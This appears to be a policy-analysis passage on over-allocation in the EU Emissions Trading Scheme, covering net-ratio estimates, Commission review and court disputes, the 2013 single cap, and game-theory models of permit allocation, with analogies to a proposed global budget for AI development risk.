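A state's firms can end up with more allowances than emissions even if the state was not too generous. They may have cut emissions to sell allowances, or produced less than expected. *Stringency and Distribution in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (Kettner, Köppl and colleagues, 2007) avoids the word "over-allocation" because it suggests that the authorities made a mistake.

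Over-allocation depends on what installations would have emitted without the scheme, which nobody can observe, so Ellerman and Buchner propose an indirect test, the net ratio. They reason that when a government sets a fair but demanding total, some of its installations should end up long and others short. If nearly all of them are long, the government probably gave out too much. The calculation is

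net ratio = (spare allowances of long installations − shortfall of short installations) ÷ the larger of the two

In Germany, 1,239 installations had a total of 46.2 million spare allowances, and 605 were short by a total of 25.3 million. Dividing the difference, 20.9 million, by 46.2 million gives a net ratio of +0.45. The installations that were short could have used more than half of the spare allowances. In Lithuania, 90 installations had 6.9 million spare allowances and only three were short, by about 7,000 in total, so the ratio is almost exactly +1. In Britain, the shortfalls came to 50.9 million and the spare allowances to 14.5 million, which gives a ratio of −0.72.

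| State | Allowances, 2005 (millions) | Emissions, 2005 (million tonnes) | Surplus as share of allowances | Net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51.1% | +1.00 |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | +12.8% | +0.98 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +12.7% | +0.82 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4.2% | +0.45 |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −4.4% | −0.34 |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7% | −0.72 |
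| Ireland | 19.2 | 22.4 | −16.4% | −0.75 |
| All 23 states | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +3.9% | +0.31 |

Poland's totals are estimates, because many of its installations had not yet reported, and its net ratio covers only those that had.

Ellerman and Buchner presume over-allocation where the ratio is above +0.6, though they admit this threshold is hard to set. Eleven states, which issued 71 percent of all allowances, fall below it. The twelve above it are France, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the eight eastern members. Their combined surplus, about 5 percent of all EU allowances, is the source of the estimate of 100 million. That estimate exceeds the EU's overall surplus of 81 million because other states were short of allowances.

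The ratio can overstate or understate over-allocation. Anything that lowers emissions across a whole country, such as a wet year in a country that can import hydropower, makes nearly all its installations long and pushes the ratio towards +1. A tight allocation to one sector can also offset a generous allocation to another. Germany's ratio is moderate, for example, even though its cement makers were 11 percent long on average in 2005 and 2006. The estimate of 100 million assumes that none of the surplus in the twelve states came from firms cutting their emissions or from unusual conditions in 2005.

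### Could something else explain the surplus?

To estimate how much firms had cut emissions, Ellerman and Buchner started from the baselines in the national plans, which put the installations' emissions at 2,078 million tonnes in about 2002. They projected each state's figure forward to 2005 using its economic growth and the recent trend in its emissions per unit of output, which gave a total of 2,150 million tonnes. Actual emissions were 144 million tonnes lower, a cut of nearly 7 percent. If that estimate is right, then without the cut installations would have needed 62 million more allowances than they received, and the EU as a whole did not over-allocate in 2005.

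This estimate is weak because firms had supplied much of the baseline data themselves and had a reason to report high numbers. If the baselines were 6.4 percent too high, there was no cut at all, and governments handed out 74 million more allowances than installations would have used without the scheme. Ellerman and Buchner doubt that the exaggeration was that large. They suggest, while calling the figure arbitrary, that the true cut was about half of the calculated one, or roughly 70 million tonnes. In that case the allowances handed out for 2005 exceeded the EU's needs by only about 10 million, and excess in some states nearly balanced real scarcity in others. The size of the over-allocation for Europe as a whole therefore depends largely on how much firms inflated their figures, which nobody had measured at the time.

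The calculation gives an implausible result for eastern Europe, where installations appear to have cut emissions by 12 percent, compared with 5 percent in the west. Late approval of several plans and delays in setting up national registries kept many eastern firms from trading, so they could hardly have responded more strongly to the carbon price. Inflated baselines are a more likely explanation, because eastern governments had poor historical data and relied more on projections. Kettner and colleagues doubt that there were large cuts anywhere in the first year. They think firms were unlikely to have already made new investments because of the scheme, or heavy industry to have reduced production, and they expect that most savings came from running existing equipment better. Ellerman and Buchner answer such doubts by arguing that in the United States, putting a price on emissions has always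 brought cuts that nobody predicted. Their final estimate of the cuts in 2005 is 50 to 200 million tonnes.

Weather explains a good deal of the 2005 surplus in Denmark and Finland, where power stations run mainly when the region's hydropower runs short. Rain was plentiful in 2005, and both countries' power sectors had more allowances than they needed. The summer of 2006 was very dry, and both had too few. Denmark's overall surplus was 29 percent in 2005 but averaged 7 percent over the two years. Denmark had also handed out 40 percent of its three-year allocation in 2005. An even distribution would have cut that year's surplus to about 15 percent.

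For the EU as a whole, the weather in 2005 was unfavourable and probably raised emissions. Gas was also expensive compared with coal, which encouraged power companies to burn more coal. That may be one reason Britain was so short of allowances, so its shortage is not due only to a strict government. Neither the weather nor fuel prices can explain the European surplus that year.

Some of the surplus in particular sectors is an accounting effect. Steelworks often pipe waste gas from their blast furnaces to a power plant, which burns it and reports the emissions. But the government gave the allowances for those emissions to the steelworks, which normally passes them on with the gas. Graichen and Graichen found that correcting for this reduces the Belgian steel industry's surplus from 37 percent to 5 percent, and turns a 15 percent shortfall at Belgian power plants into a 3 percent surplus. The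 correction does not change national totals, but comparisons between steel and power are less reliable without it.

Another possible explanation is honest forecasting error. Governments set their totals close to expected emissions, so even a small mistake could turn a shortage into a surplus. If the mistakes were independent, about as many installations should have had a shortfall as a surplus. But Graichen and Graichen counted 6,536 installations with a surplus of up to 100,000 allowances a year and 2,407 with a shortfall of up to 100,000. When they grouped installations by country and sector, 139 groups had a surplus and 29 had a shortfall.

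This imbalance does not prove that governments knew their forecasts were too high, because forecasters who share a wrong assumption about energy use will all err in the same direction. Failure to foresee a slump is unlikely to be the shared mistake, since the EU's economy grew almost 6 percent from 2002 to 2005, and the eastern members' economies grew 15 percent. Bart's point about safety margins fits better, because most surpluses were small, and thousands of them together made up a significant part of the total. Under that explanation, officials habitually left each firm a little room.

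Two later estimates do not rely on the firms' baselines. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used a statistical model of each country's historical industrial emissions to predict emissions without the scheme. They found that governments over-allocated 376 million allowances over the three years, about 6 percent of the total. Emissions were 107 million tonnes lower than predicted in some places and 119 million tonnes higher in others, so the scheme seemed to have raised emissions slightly overall. They call the 119 million tonnes "emissions inflation" and suggest that over-allocation contributed to it, along with uncertainty about how governments would hand out allowances later. A firm that expects its next quota to depend on its current emissions has a reason not to cut them.

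In the journal version, which has the same title, Anderson and Di Maria (2011) revised all three numbers. Over-allocation fell to 280 million, the cuts rose to 247 million tonnes and emissions inflation fell to 73 million. On these figures the scheme lowered emissions by about 174 million tonnes. This reverses the sign of the overall effect, which is a reason not to rely on either version's estimate of the cuts. The estimates of over-allocation changed less. Averaged over three years, they are about 125 million and 93 million a year, on either side of the 100 million that Ellerman and Buchner reached by a different method.

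### Did governments mean to protect industry?

Some sectors received much more of the surplus than others. The table shows each sector's surplus or shortfall in 2005, which Ellerman and Buchner calculated as a percentage of its allowances.

| Sector | Fifteen older members | Eight eastern members |
|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | −6.8% | +14.8% |
| Cement and lime | +4.5% | +27.7% |
| Refineries | +6.0% | +22.7% |
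| Glass | +8.7% | +23.5% |
| Iron, steel and coke | +15.5% | +56.5% |
| Ceramics, bricks and tiles | +16.8% | +22.7% |
| Pulp and paper | +18.6% | +36.2% |

In the west, every manufacturing sector received more allowances than it needed to cover its emissions, while the power sector received too few. According to Buchner and colleagues, officials usually estimated what manufacturers would need, gave them that amount, and left the remainder for power companies. Governments deliberately placed the shortage on power companies because these companies did not compete with firms outside Europe and could cut emissions fairly cheaply by burning gas instead of coal. Kettner and colleagues add that power companies could pass the cost of allowances on to their customers.

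Governments with strict Kyoto targets also spared their industries. Denmark's target was about 26 percent below its recent emissions, yet it issued allowances for about 3 percent more than its installations had recently emitted. Poland and Hungary, whose targets were about 40 percent above their recent emissions, also set totals fairly close to what their installations emitted. Across the ten plans, Buchner and colleagues found no relation between how far a state was from its target and how many allowances it issued. States that were going to miss their targets planned to buy credits from abroad, which moved part of the cost from factories to taxpayers.

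The rules for new and closing factories are the clearest sign that governments were competing. All 25 governments reserved free allowances for new factories, and most took allowances away from factories that closed. An ordinary free allowance does little to keep a factory open, because the owner could close it and still sell the allowance. If closing means losing the allowances, they subsidize staying open. In Germany, supporters of the rule warned that without it the scheme would pay a "shut-down premium". Germany and some other states also let owners move allowances from an old factory to a new one in the same country. Officials knew that these rules distorted investment and adopted them anyway, and the Irish government overruled its own independent agency on this point.

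Lobbying does not explain these rules well, because existing firms wanted to keep their allowances after closing a factory and did not want a reserve for newcomers that would leave less for themselves. Buchner and colleagues conclude that governments acted on a more general belief that continued production deserves allowances. Graichen and Graichen put more weight on lobbying, and say that business associations pushed governments hard for favourable plans. Both could be right, since a government that already wants to keep factories at home is easier to persuade.

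This evidence shows that western governments chose to shield manufacturers from the shortage, but not that they knowingly gave them more allowances than they would use. A government that tried to give steelmakers exactly what they needed, and guessed slightly high, would have produced much the same figures. Steel and paper output also dipped for part of 2005, which made both industries' surpluses larger than planned, although they still averaged 18 and 19 percent over 2005 and 2006. Establishing intent would require knowing what officials privately expected when they wrote the plans. The closest available evidence is that governments had asked for about 290 million more allowances over the three years than the Commission eventually allowed, but that could also reflect cautious forecasting.

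Protecting firms from foreign competition does not explain the surpluses in Eastern Europe and France well. In the ten states that joined the EU in 2004, power and heating plants received 47 million of the 67 million spare allowances a year in 2005 and 2006. In France they received 17 million of 23 million. If governments had been generous only to firms with foreign competitors, those plants should have been short of allowances. A simpler explanation is that these states were already within their Kyoto limits and had no shortage to pass on. But states with room to be generous did not always use it. Britain had also met its target, yet it set the strictest total of the ten countries that Buchner and colleagues studied, about 10 percent below recent emissions.

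Over-allocation on this scale was not necessarily quota inflation. Lithuania could give its power stations twice the allowances they needed and still meet its Kyoto target, and Denmark could meet its own target by buying credits. It is harder to say whether the plans broke the EU's rule against issuing more allowances than were likely to be needed, because that rule depended on the governments' own forecasts.

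The western pattern matters more for an AI budget than the eastern one. Western governments could favour steel and paper because their power sectors could absorb the shortage without losing business abroad. But frontier AI developers compete internationally, as steelmakers do.

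## Did central review and a single European cap stop the inflation?

The European Commission could reject governments' national plans, and it cut the totals in both of the first two trading periods. The first cuts still left a surplus because the Commission had no reliable emissions data to check the governments' forecasts against. For the second period, it started from verified emissions and removed far more of the excess. Poland and Estonia then convinced the EU's courts that the Commission had exceeded its powers, though Poland gained no extra allowances. Since 2013 a single European cap has replaced the national totals. This ended quota inflation by states, but a surplus still built up, and industries directed their requests for free allowances to the EU instead.

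### The power to reject a plan

The Commission had three months to reject all or part of a plan. It could do so only if the plan broke the directive's criteria or its rule on free allocation, and it had to give reasons. A government could not fix its final total until the Commission had accepted any changes. A committee of officials from all the member states also discussed each plan, so each government heard what the others thought of its figures.

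Ellerman (2009), in *The EU's Emissions Trading Scheme*, describes how the Commission used this power in the first round. It concentrated on the national total, the list of installations, and any provision that let a government change a firm's allowances later. It left the division among firms to governments. It never formally rejected a plan, but approved plans on condition that the government made changes, which the two sides had usually negotiated in private. Every government accepted the changes. Only Germany and Britain went to court, on fairly technical points.

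The ban on changing allocations later protected the incentive to cut emissions. If a government could take allowances back from a factory whose emissions turned out low, a factory that bought cleaner equipment would lose the allowances it had hoped to sell. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)725* (2006) adds that officials cannot reliably tell why a factory emitted less than they expected. An AI budget would need a similar ban on increases, since a quota does not limit a developer if the government can raise it whenever the developer runs short.

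### How much the first review removed

The sources give different figures for the size of the first cuts. Ellerman and Buchner put them at 290 million allowances over three years, about 4 percent of the roughly 6.6 billion that governments were left with. Ellerman's later paper puts them at about 15 percent, which would be nearly a billion allowances, but gives no calculation. Measuring the cut against the proposed total instead of the final one doesn't explain the gap, because it makes the 290 million a slightly smaller share.

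The lower figure is easier to believe. The European Commission (2005) cut Poland's plan, one of the four largest in the EU, by 141.3 million allowances, or 16.5 percent. That cut alone is almost half of the 290 million. Ellerman's 15 percent could be right only if the Commission had cut the other plans nearly as deeply as Poland's.

The 290 million allowances the Commission removed over three years come to about 97 million a year, close to Ellerman and Buchner's estimate of the over-allocation that remained in 2005. If everything the Commission removed was excess, it eliminated roughly half of the total excess. On the same assumption, the share was slightly higher in Poland, which had asked for about 285 million allowances a year. The Commission cut 47 million from that request, and Polish installations still ended 2005 with about 30 million more than they needed.

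Ellerman describes this first round as a negotiation in which neither side knew the true emissions, or even exactly which installations the scheme covered. No state had an international limit to meet before 2008, either. A reviewer in that position can question a forecast that looks too high but has little basis for proposing a different one.

### Verified emissions as the yardstick

The verified figures for 2005 came out in May 2006, a few weeks before governments had to submit their plans for 2008–2012. From then on, the Commission judged each proposed total against what a country's installations had actually emitted. It used one formula for every state:

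maximum yearly cap = 2005 emissions × growth factor × carbon intensity factor + newly covered emissions

The growth factor is the expected size of the economy in 2010 relative to 2005. The carbon intensity factor is the same ratio for emissions per unit of economic output, and is below 1 if production becomes cleaner. Both came from EU-wide projections, so a government could not choose a convenient forecast. The last term covers plants that a state had left out of its first plan.

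Two parts of the formula still depended on judgement. The Commission treated 2005 as a normal year unless a state could show exceptional circumstances. It also assumed that carbon intensity would improve half a percentage point a year faster than it had projected, reasoning that energy prices and new policies would encourage savings.

Poland's case shows how the formula worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2012) records that Poland asked for 284.6 million allowances a year in June 2006, almost exactly what it had wanted the first time. Its installations had emitted only an estimated 205.4 million tonnes in 2005. The Commission set a ceiling of 208.5 million, 76.1 million less than Poland had requested.

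About 6.3 million allowances in the ceiling were for newly covered plants, leaving 202.2 million for the rest. Dividing that by 205.4 million gives 0.98, so the two factors multiplied together must have come to slightly less than 1. If the Commission expected the Polish economy to grow by a quarter, for example, it must have expected emissions per unit of output to drop by about 21 percent. The extra half-point a year accounted for only 5 or 6 million allowances, so nearly all of the cut came from replacing Poland's starting point with verified emissions.

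A state that was not on course for its Kyoto target could justify a generous plan by promising to buy credits abroad or cut emissions from transport, so the Commission also asked these states for evidence, such as signed contracts and a budget. If the evidence was missing, the Commission reduced the state's cap by the unsupported amount multiplied by the trading sector's share of national emissions. For example, if a state promised to buy credits for 10 million tonnes a year without budgeting for them, and its trading sector produced 40 percent of its emissions, it would lose 4 million allowances a year.

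Several of the deepest cuts were in eastern Europe. The European Commission almost halved Estonia's plan (European Commission, 2007). It cut Bulgaria's by more than a third (European Commission, *Emissions trading*, 2007) and Romania's by a fifth (OPCOM, *Emissions trading*). It announced the Czech and Polish cuts together (European Commission, 2007). Except for Poland's, the proposed amounts in the table are calculated back from the percentage cuts.

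| State | Proposed, 2008–12 (millions a year) | Allowed (millions a year) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 24.3 | 12.7 | 47.8% |
| Bulgaria | 67.6 | 42.3 | 37.4% |
| Poland | 284.6 | 208.5 | 26.7% |
| Romania | 95.7 | 75.9 | 20.7% |
| Czech Republic | 101.9 | 86.8 | 14.8% |

The Commission cut the proposals by more than 10 percent and fixed the EU-wide cap at 2.08 billion allowances a year. Here Ellerman's estimate agrees with the official figure. For the 25 states that were members in 2005, he calculates that the new cap was 12 percent below the first cap and 5 percent below verified emissions.

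The new totals also reflected the states' circumstances better. Ellerman finds that, on average, the ten newer members received allowances for 3 percent more than their 2005 emissions, and the fifteen older ones received 7 percent less. Spain had the most demanding total. Its installations had emitted 6 percent more than their first-period allowances covered, and its new total was 17 percent below the old one.

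The Commission had the same legal power in both rounds but used it more effectively in the second, because a government that disagreed now had to explain away its own firms' verified reports. A global body reviewing national AI quotas would start where the Commission was in 2004, without any comparable record of past risk.

### Poland and Estonia go to court

Nine of the ten eastern European members sued the Commission over their caps. Slovakia dropped its case after a small increase in its cap. Poland and Estonia won theirs on 23 September 2009, when the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's decisions on their caps.

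Poland's case was about who had the right to set its total number of allowances. The Commission argued that it could treat states equally only by applying the same method and data to all of them. The Commission took its emissions figures from the installations and its growth estimates from national statistics. It also argued that the market could not reduce emissions unless allowances were scarce. Poland replied that the directive was meant to meet the Kyoto targets at the least cost to the economy, and did not oblige a country to cut more than its international commitments required.

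The judges found that the Commission had wrongly replaced Poland's data with its own, instead of showing why Poland's broke the criteria, and had wrongly set a binding maximum. The directive let the member state decide the national total. The Commission could check a plan and reject it if it was unlawful, but it could not write the replacement.

The Commission appealed and lost in March 2012, when the Court of Justice ruled that it could not use the principle of equal treatment to take over a power that belonged to states. Even if central ceilings would have made the scheme work better, only the EU's legislature could authorise them. The Commission could still use its own model to compare plans, and it could tell a government which total it would accept, as long as that total was not binding.

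Britain and Denmark intervened on the Commission's side. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia supported Poland at one stage or another.

The rulings had little effect on the cap. Allowance prices fell after the first judgment, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Annuls Commission´s Decision on Poland and Estonia NAPs*, presumably because traders expected more allowances to reach the market. But the European Commission said the annulment of its decisions did not mean the original plans were approved, so neither country could issue additional allowances yet. In December 2009 it rejected both plans again, this time without naming an acceptable total.

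Poland submitted a new plan in April 2010. EUbusiness reports that it kept the total at 208.5 million a year, the ceiling the court had annulled, and changed only some technical rules about a reserve. The Commission rejected Estonia's revised plan in April 2011 because the total was still too high, according to Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2011). That December it approved a plan with a lower total, which MLex's *EC Statement* (2011) describes as in line with the Commission's recommendations. The final judgment came with nine months left in the trading period. Koh (2010), in *Approval of revised Polish NAP draws a neat line under dispute*, had suggested that Poland's settlement could reduce other states' chances of winning larger totals.

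The Commission therefore lost the legal argument but largely kept the cap, because a state had to wait for approval before issuing more allowances and each rejected plan used up part of the trading period. A global AI body that could only reject plans could gain the same advantage if developers could not use allowances it had not approved. If developers could keep training models during the dispute, delay would help the state that had asked for too much.

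### One cap from 2013

By the time of the final ruling, the EU had changed the law. A 2009 amendment to the directive abolished national plans from 2013 and replaced the national totals with a single EU-wide cap. The cap falls every year by a fixed amount, initially 1.74 percent of the 2008–2012 average. These cuts brought the cap to 21 percent below 2005 emissions by 2020. Auctions became the normal way to distribute allowances, and most power companies had to buy all of theirs.

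Manufacturers still received free allowances, but under common rules. For each product, officials set a benchmark in allowances per tonne produced, based on the average performance of the most efficient plants (Agence Europe, *Poland unsuccessful on allocation of free emissions quotas in 2013*, 2013). A plant's basic entitlement was the benchmark multiplied by its past output. For example, a factory that had made a million tonnes a year, with a benchmark of 0.8, would start from 800,000 allowances. If it emitted 900,000 tonnes, it would be at least 100,000 allowances short. Under the old plans, high past emissions could have earned it a larger quota.

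Common rules addressed firms' complaint that identical factories received different numbers of allowances in different countries. But they also meant that a government could not obtain easier terms for a poor country through its factories' quotas. Ellerman points out that auctions avoid this problem, because all firms face the same rules while poorer states receive more of the allowances to auction, and so more of the money.

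Under the Commission's 2008 proposal, states would share 90 percent of the auctioned allowances in proportion to their 2005 emissions. The rest would go to selected states, mostly poorer ones, raising Italy's share by 2 percent and Latvia's by 56 percent. Governments could bargain over the revenue without increasing the total number of allowances.

The same principle applied to an exception that let some member states, mostly in the east, keep giving power plants free allowances. Mondo Visione's *EU emissions trading rules on transitional free allocation of allowances* explains that these allowances came out of the state's own auction share. A government could still favour its power companies, but it gave up the auction revenue, and the total number of allowances stayed the same.

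Poland challenged the new benchmarks too, arguing that they discriminated against coal-burning plants. This time, in March 2013, it lost. The legislature had by then given the Commission the power that the courts had found it lacked in the earlier case.

### A surplus without national inflation

Even so, firms and traders held about 2 billion unused allowances by the start of 2013, nearly a full year's cap, and their price fell below 5 euros that year. Most of the surplus came from the recession that began in 2008 and from cheap credits that firms had bought outside the EU.

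The Commission's formula had no protection against a recession. In 2006 the Commission projected that between 2005 and 2010 the economy would grow by 50 percent in Latvia, 37 percent in Lithuania, 27 percent in Ireland and 20 percent in Greece. All four went into deep recessions instead. Verified data had corrected the starting point, but the cap still included a forecast, this time made by the Commission, so there were too many allowances even though no state had inflated its quota.

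Central control did make the surplus easier to reduce. The EU postponed the auction of 900 million allowances, and since 2019 an automatic reserve has withheld allowances from auction when too many are in circulation. Under the old system, each government would have had to revise its own plan. Even so, the reserve started more than a decade after the recession began.

Protection for exporters also continued. The EU keeps a common list, the carbon leakage list, of industries it considers likely to move production abroad because of carbon costs. The UK government's *UK's National Implementation Measures submission* (2011) states that these industries would receive 100 percent of their benchmark throughout 2013–2020. Other industries started at 80 percent and fell to 30 percent by 2020. The factory in the example would get 800,000 allowances in 2013 if its industry was on the list and 640,000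 if it was not.

Industry associations therefore lobbied successfully in Brussels to get on the list and stay there. The first list covered the great majority of industrial emissions, partly because an industry could qualify just by trading heavily with countries outside the EU. When the Commission renewed the list in 2014, it assumed an allowance price of 30 euros, which made more industries look vulnerable than the market price of about 6 euros would have.

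This lobbying did less damage to the climate than lobbying under the national plans, when a generous government could add allowances to the European total. Free allowances now had to fit within a fixed share of the single cap. When claims exceeded that share, the Commission reduced them all by the same percentage, so one industry's gain came at the expense of other firms.

In 2026 free allocation is shrinking but has not ended. The list for 2021–2030 has 63 industries and parts of industries, most of which still qualify for their full benchmark. For steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers and some other goods, the EU is replacing free allowances with a charge on the carbon in imports. A 2023 law cuts free allowances for these goods by 2.5 percent in 2026 and ends them in 2034, 29 years after the market opened.

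The EU now shields its manufacturers from foreign competitors, much as its member states once did separately. If a global AI budget covered every developer, there would be no outside competitors to cite as a reason for special treatment. But if it left out even one major state, the states that joined would again have a reason to shield their developers from outside competition.

### What a global system would lack

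Ellerman studied the European scheme as a possible model for a global one. The September 2008 version of his paper came a year before the first court rulings, while the rules for 2013 were still under debate. Some of his findings were encouraging. Governments with weak institutions caught up within a few years, even though Poland's registry opened eighteen months late. Payments between countries also caused little trouble. Hardly anyone objected when British firms sent about 500 million euros abroad for allowances in 2006. Governments might react differently if the money went to a military rival's AI companies.

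Ellerman was less optimistic about finding a central body. The Commission already existed, with staff, legal powers and working relations with every government. It reviewed plans, commissioned studies, wrote guidance and helped officials who did not know how to prepare a plan, but it cannot do the same job for the world. Ellerman thought that a replacement might emerge as separate carbon markets linked up, much as the World Trade Organization grew out of expanding trade. Without one, he expected a far more disjointed system than Europe's, or no system at all.

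The other missing feature is what Ellerman calls club benefits, the advantages of belonging to the EU. The eastern members joined after others had designed the scheme, and all but one could meet their Kyoto targets without it. One Polish contributor to the study of the national plans called it "an ill-fitting suit". Yet these states accepted the first cuts, and those that sued over the second kept trading under the Commission's caps while they waited for a ruling. Ellerman's explanation is that they stood to lose access to European markets and the free movement of workers and capital. He concludes that a global scheme would also need side benefits, because a treaty and a shared concern would probably not hold it together.

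Ellerman doubted that the world could copy the centralised system then planned for 2013. He expected governments in a global scheme to keep much of the control over their own caps, registries and monitoring, so he considered the trial period of 2005–2007 the better precedent, even though states over-allocated most freely then. He accepted this because the trial created a carbon price and produced the verified data that later made tighter caps possible, and he thought it made sense to bring every country in first and tighten the limits later. With AI, a lenient first period could itself permit the catastrophe, and it would prepare for stricter limits only if assessors produced risk figures as reliable as the emissions reports of 2005.

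## When does a government gain by giving its own firms too much?

A government gains from issuing one more allowance if its firms benefit more from it than its people lose from the extra harm, and if it doesn't have to take the allowance from anyone else at home. In economic models of carbon markets where states choose their own totals, the price of an allowance falls to half the harm it permits when there are two states, and further when there are more. If an international agreement fixes each state's total, a government can give one firm more only by giving its other firms less. Leaving the division to states can then be cheaper than doing it centrally, because states know their own firms better.

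### A game between two governments

D’Amato and Valentini (2006), in *The Allocation of Tradeable Emission Permits within Federal Systems (or Economic Unions)*, model two countries whose firms share one allowance market. The firms sell the same product in a third country, and each unit they make causes one unit of pollution, which harms both countries. The game has two stages:

1. Each government decides how many allowances to give its own firms.
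2. The firms trade allowances and decide how much to produce. No single firm is large enough to affect the price of an allowance, p.

The solution starts with the firms. A firm that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so even a free allowance costs the firm p to use. The firm therefore expands until the profit on one more unit, before counting the allowance, has dropped to p:

output price − cost of making one more unit = p

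If a government issues one more allowance, its firms receive something worth p, which D'Amato and Valentini call the wealth effect. The extra supply also lowers the price slightly. This price effect hurts the country if its firms sell allowances and helps it if they buy them. The world's pollution also rises by one unit, which causes extra harm of D′.

A single authority acting for both countries counts all of D′. It can ignore the price effect, because one country's loss on allowance sales is the other's gain. It stops issuing allowances when p = D′, which is the best outcome for the two countries together.

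A government acting alone counts only the share of the harm that its own people bear, βᵢ. If it issues aᵢ allowances and its firms use qᵢ of them, it stops when

p + p′(aᵢ − qᵢ) = βᵢD′

Here p′ is the change in price caused by one more allowance, which is negative, and aᵢ − qᵢ is the number of allowances its firms sell. Adding the two governments' conditions together removes the middle term, since one country's sales are the other's purchases. The harm shares add up to 1, so 2p = D′, or

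p = D′/2

Firms then pay half of the harm that each unit causes, and they produce too much.

The paper has no numerical example, so the numbers here are invented. The output price is 10, producing q units costs q²/2, and the total harm is Q²/4, where Q is the two countries' combined output. One more unit costs a firm q to make, so each country produces 10 − p units, which means p = 10 − Q/2. One more unit of pollution adds D′ = Q/2 to the total harm.

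- Under a single authority, 10 − Q/2 = Q/2, so Q = 10 and p = 5.
- Under separate choice, 10 − Q/2 = Q/4, so Q = 13.3 and p = 3.33.
- With no cap at all, p = 0 and Q = 20.

Profits minus harm come to 50 under the single authority, 44.4 under separate choice and 0 with no cap. In this example, separate choice is much better than no cap, but it allows a third more pollution than the single authority does.

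The numbers also show why the best total doesn't last if governments can change it. Suppose each country starts with 5 allowances and bears half the harm, and one government issues a sixth. The price drops from 5 to 4.5, and both countries now produce 5.5 units. That government's firms use half of the new allowance and sell the other half abroad. Their profit rises by 4.6 and the harm to their country rises by 2.6, so their country gains 2, while the other country loses 2.5.

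Each government in this game considers only its own firms' profits and its own people's losses. That is enough to make it give its firms too much, even though it isn't trying to build a national champion or hurt a rival. Competition over AI would change these payoffs.

### Foreign harm and the price effect

D'Amato and Valentini attribute the excess to each government ignoring both the harm its allowances cause abroad and their effect on the price that foreign firms pay or receive. In the example above, only the foreign harm matters. The countries are identical, so they don't trade allowances and the price effect is zero.

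The price effect appears when the countries bear different shares of the harm. Suppose one bears 75 percent and the other 25 percent. The total is still 13.3 allowances, because the shares add up to 1, but the high-harm government issues only 3.3 while the low-harm government issues 10. Each country still uses 6.7, so the low-harm country sells 3.3 allowances to the other.

In this case the low-harm government stops at 10 because further allowances would lower the price of those its firms sell. If both governments treated the price as fixed, the low-harm one would issue 16 and the other none. Using a later version of the model, D’Amato and Valentini (2011) conclude in *A Note on International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices* that the gains and losses from the price change cancel out across countries and only redistribute income.

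The low-harm government issues 10 allowances, exactly what its firms would use with no cap. If it bore less than a quarter of the harm, it would issue more than 10, which is over-allocation in the strict sense. With equal shares of the harm, each government issues 6.7, well below what its firms would use with no cap. A government with a large stake in avoiding the harm may therefore inflate its quota, but in this model only a government with a small stake and foreign buyers for its surplus over-allocates.

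The 2011 version also covers pollution that stays within the country where it occurs. An extra allowance lowers the allowance price everywhere, so some of the extra pollution happens abroad, and the government that issued the allowance ignores the harm there. With two identical countries, half of it does, so each government again counts only half the harm. The same would apply to smaller AI accidents that affect only the country where they happen, if firms could trade allowances across borders.

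Moving to central choice raises the two countries' combined payoff, but one of them may lose. With the 75–25 split, the low-harm country has a payoff of 44.4 under separate choice. If a central authority gave each country 5 allowances, its payoff would drop to 31.3, while the high-harm country's would rise from 0 to 18.8. The low-harm country would need about 2.6 of the other's allowances to be as well off as before. The high-harm country could give up that many here and still gain, but D'Amato and Valentini prove that in some cases no redistribution of allowances would get every country to agree.

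### More states, and harm that falls on outsiders

The same addition works for any number of states. If n states issue allowances and together bear all the harm, their conditions add up to np = D′, so

p = D′/n

The 2011 paper derives a slightly more general version of this rule, in which the price equals the average of the states' own marginal harms. If the same firms and harm in the numerical example were divided among ten states, p would be D′/10 and total use would be 18.2, or 91 percent of what firms would use with no cap.

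AI risk complicates this because the states that host frontier developers have only a minority of the world's people. Suppose two states issue all the allowances but together bear only 45 percent of the harm, an illustrative figure. Neither of D'Amato and Valentini's papers works through this case, but the same method applies. Adding the two conditions now gives 2p = 0.45D′, so p = 0.225D′ and the total is about 16.3.

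An agreement between the two issuing states would solve only part of this problem. If they chose their total jointly, they would set p = 0.45D′ and stop at 13.8. They would have no reason to go down to 10, the best total for the world, because the people who would benefit most live elsewhere. The two states' profits minus their own harm come to 63.8 at a total of 10, less than the 66.6 they get at 16.3.

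The order in which governments announce their quotas also affects the total. MacKenzie, in *On the sequential choice of tradable permit allocations*, notes that EU members submitted their first allocation plans over many months, the last in January 2005. In the paper's model, one government announces before the other. If the second government responds to a larger quota by cutting its own by a smaller amount, the total is even higher than when both choose at once. If it responds by raising its own, the first government has a reason to set a smaller quota, and the total is lower.

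In the example with equal harm, the second government cuts its quota by half an allowance for each extra allowance the first government issues. The first government takes advantage of this by issuing 10 allowances, and the second issues 5, for a total of 15. The first government's payoff is 25, as high as under a single authority, while the second's drops to 12.5.

To express these results in units of AI risk, let the best total of 10 stand for the budget of 1,000 units.

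| Who sets the quotas | Price of an allowance | Total in the example | Units of risk | Profits minus all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 5.00 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Two states that bear all the harm | 3.33 | 13.3 | 1,333 | 44.4 |
| The same two states, one announcing first | 2.50 | 15.0 | 1,500 | 37.5 |
| Two states that bear 45% of the harm | 1.84 | 16.3 | 1,633 | 30.0 |
| Nobody (no cap) | 0 | 20.0 | 2,000 | 0 |

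With two states that bear 45 percent of the harm, the world's annual risk would be about 1 in 610 instead of 1 in 1,000.

These totals are probably too low for AI, because the example assumes that each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the one before, which makes governments more careful as the total grows. The expected harm from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the loss, so each unit of risk adds the same expected harm. If each unit in the example caused harm of 5, a single authority would still choose 1,000 units, but two states bearing all the harm would permit 1,500, and two states bearing 45 percent of it would permit 1,775.

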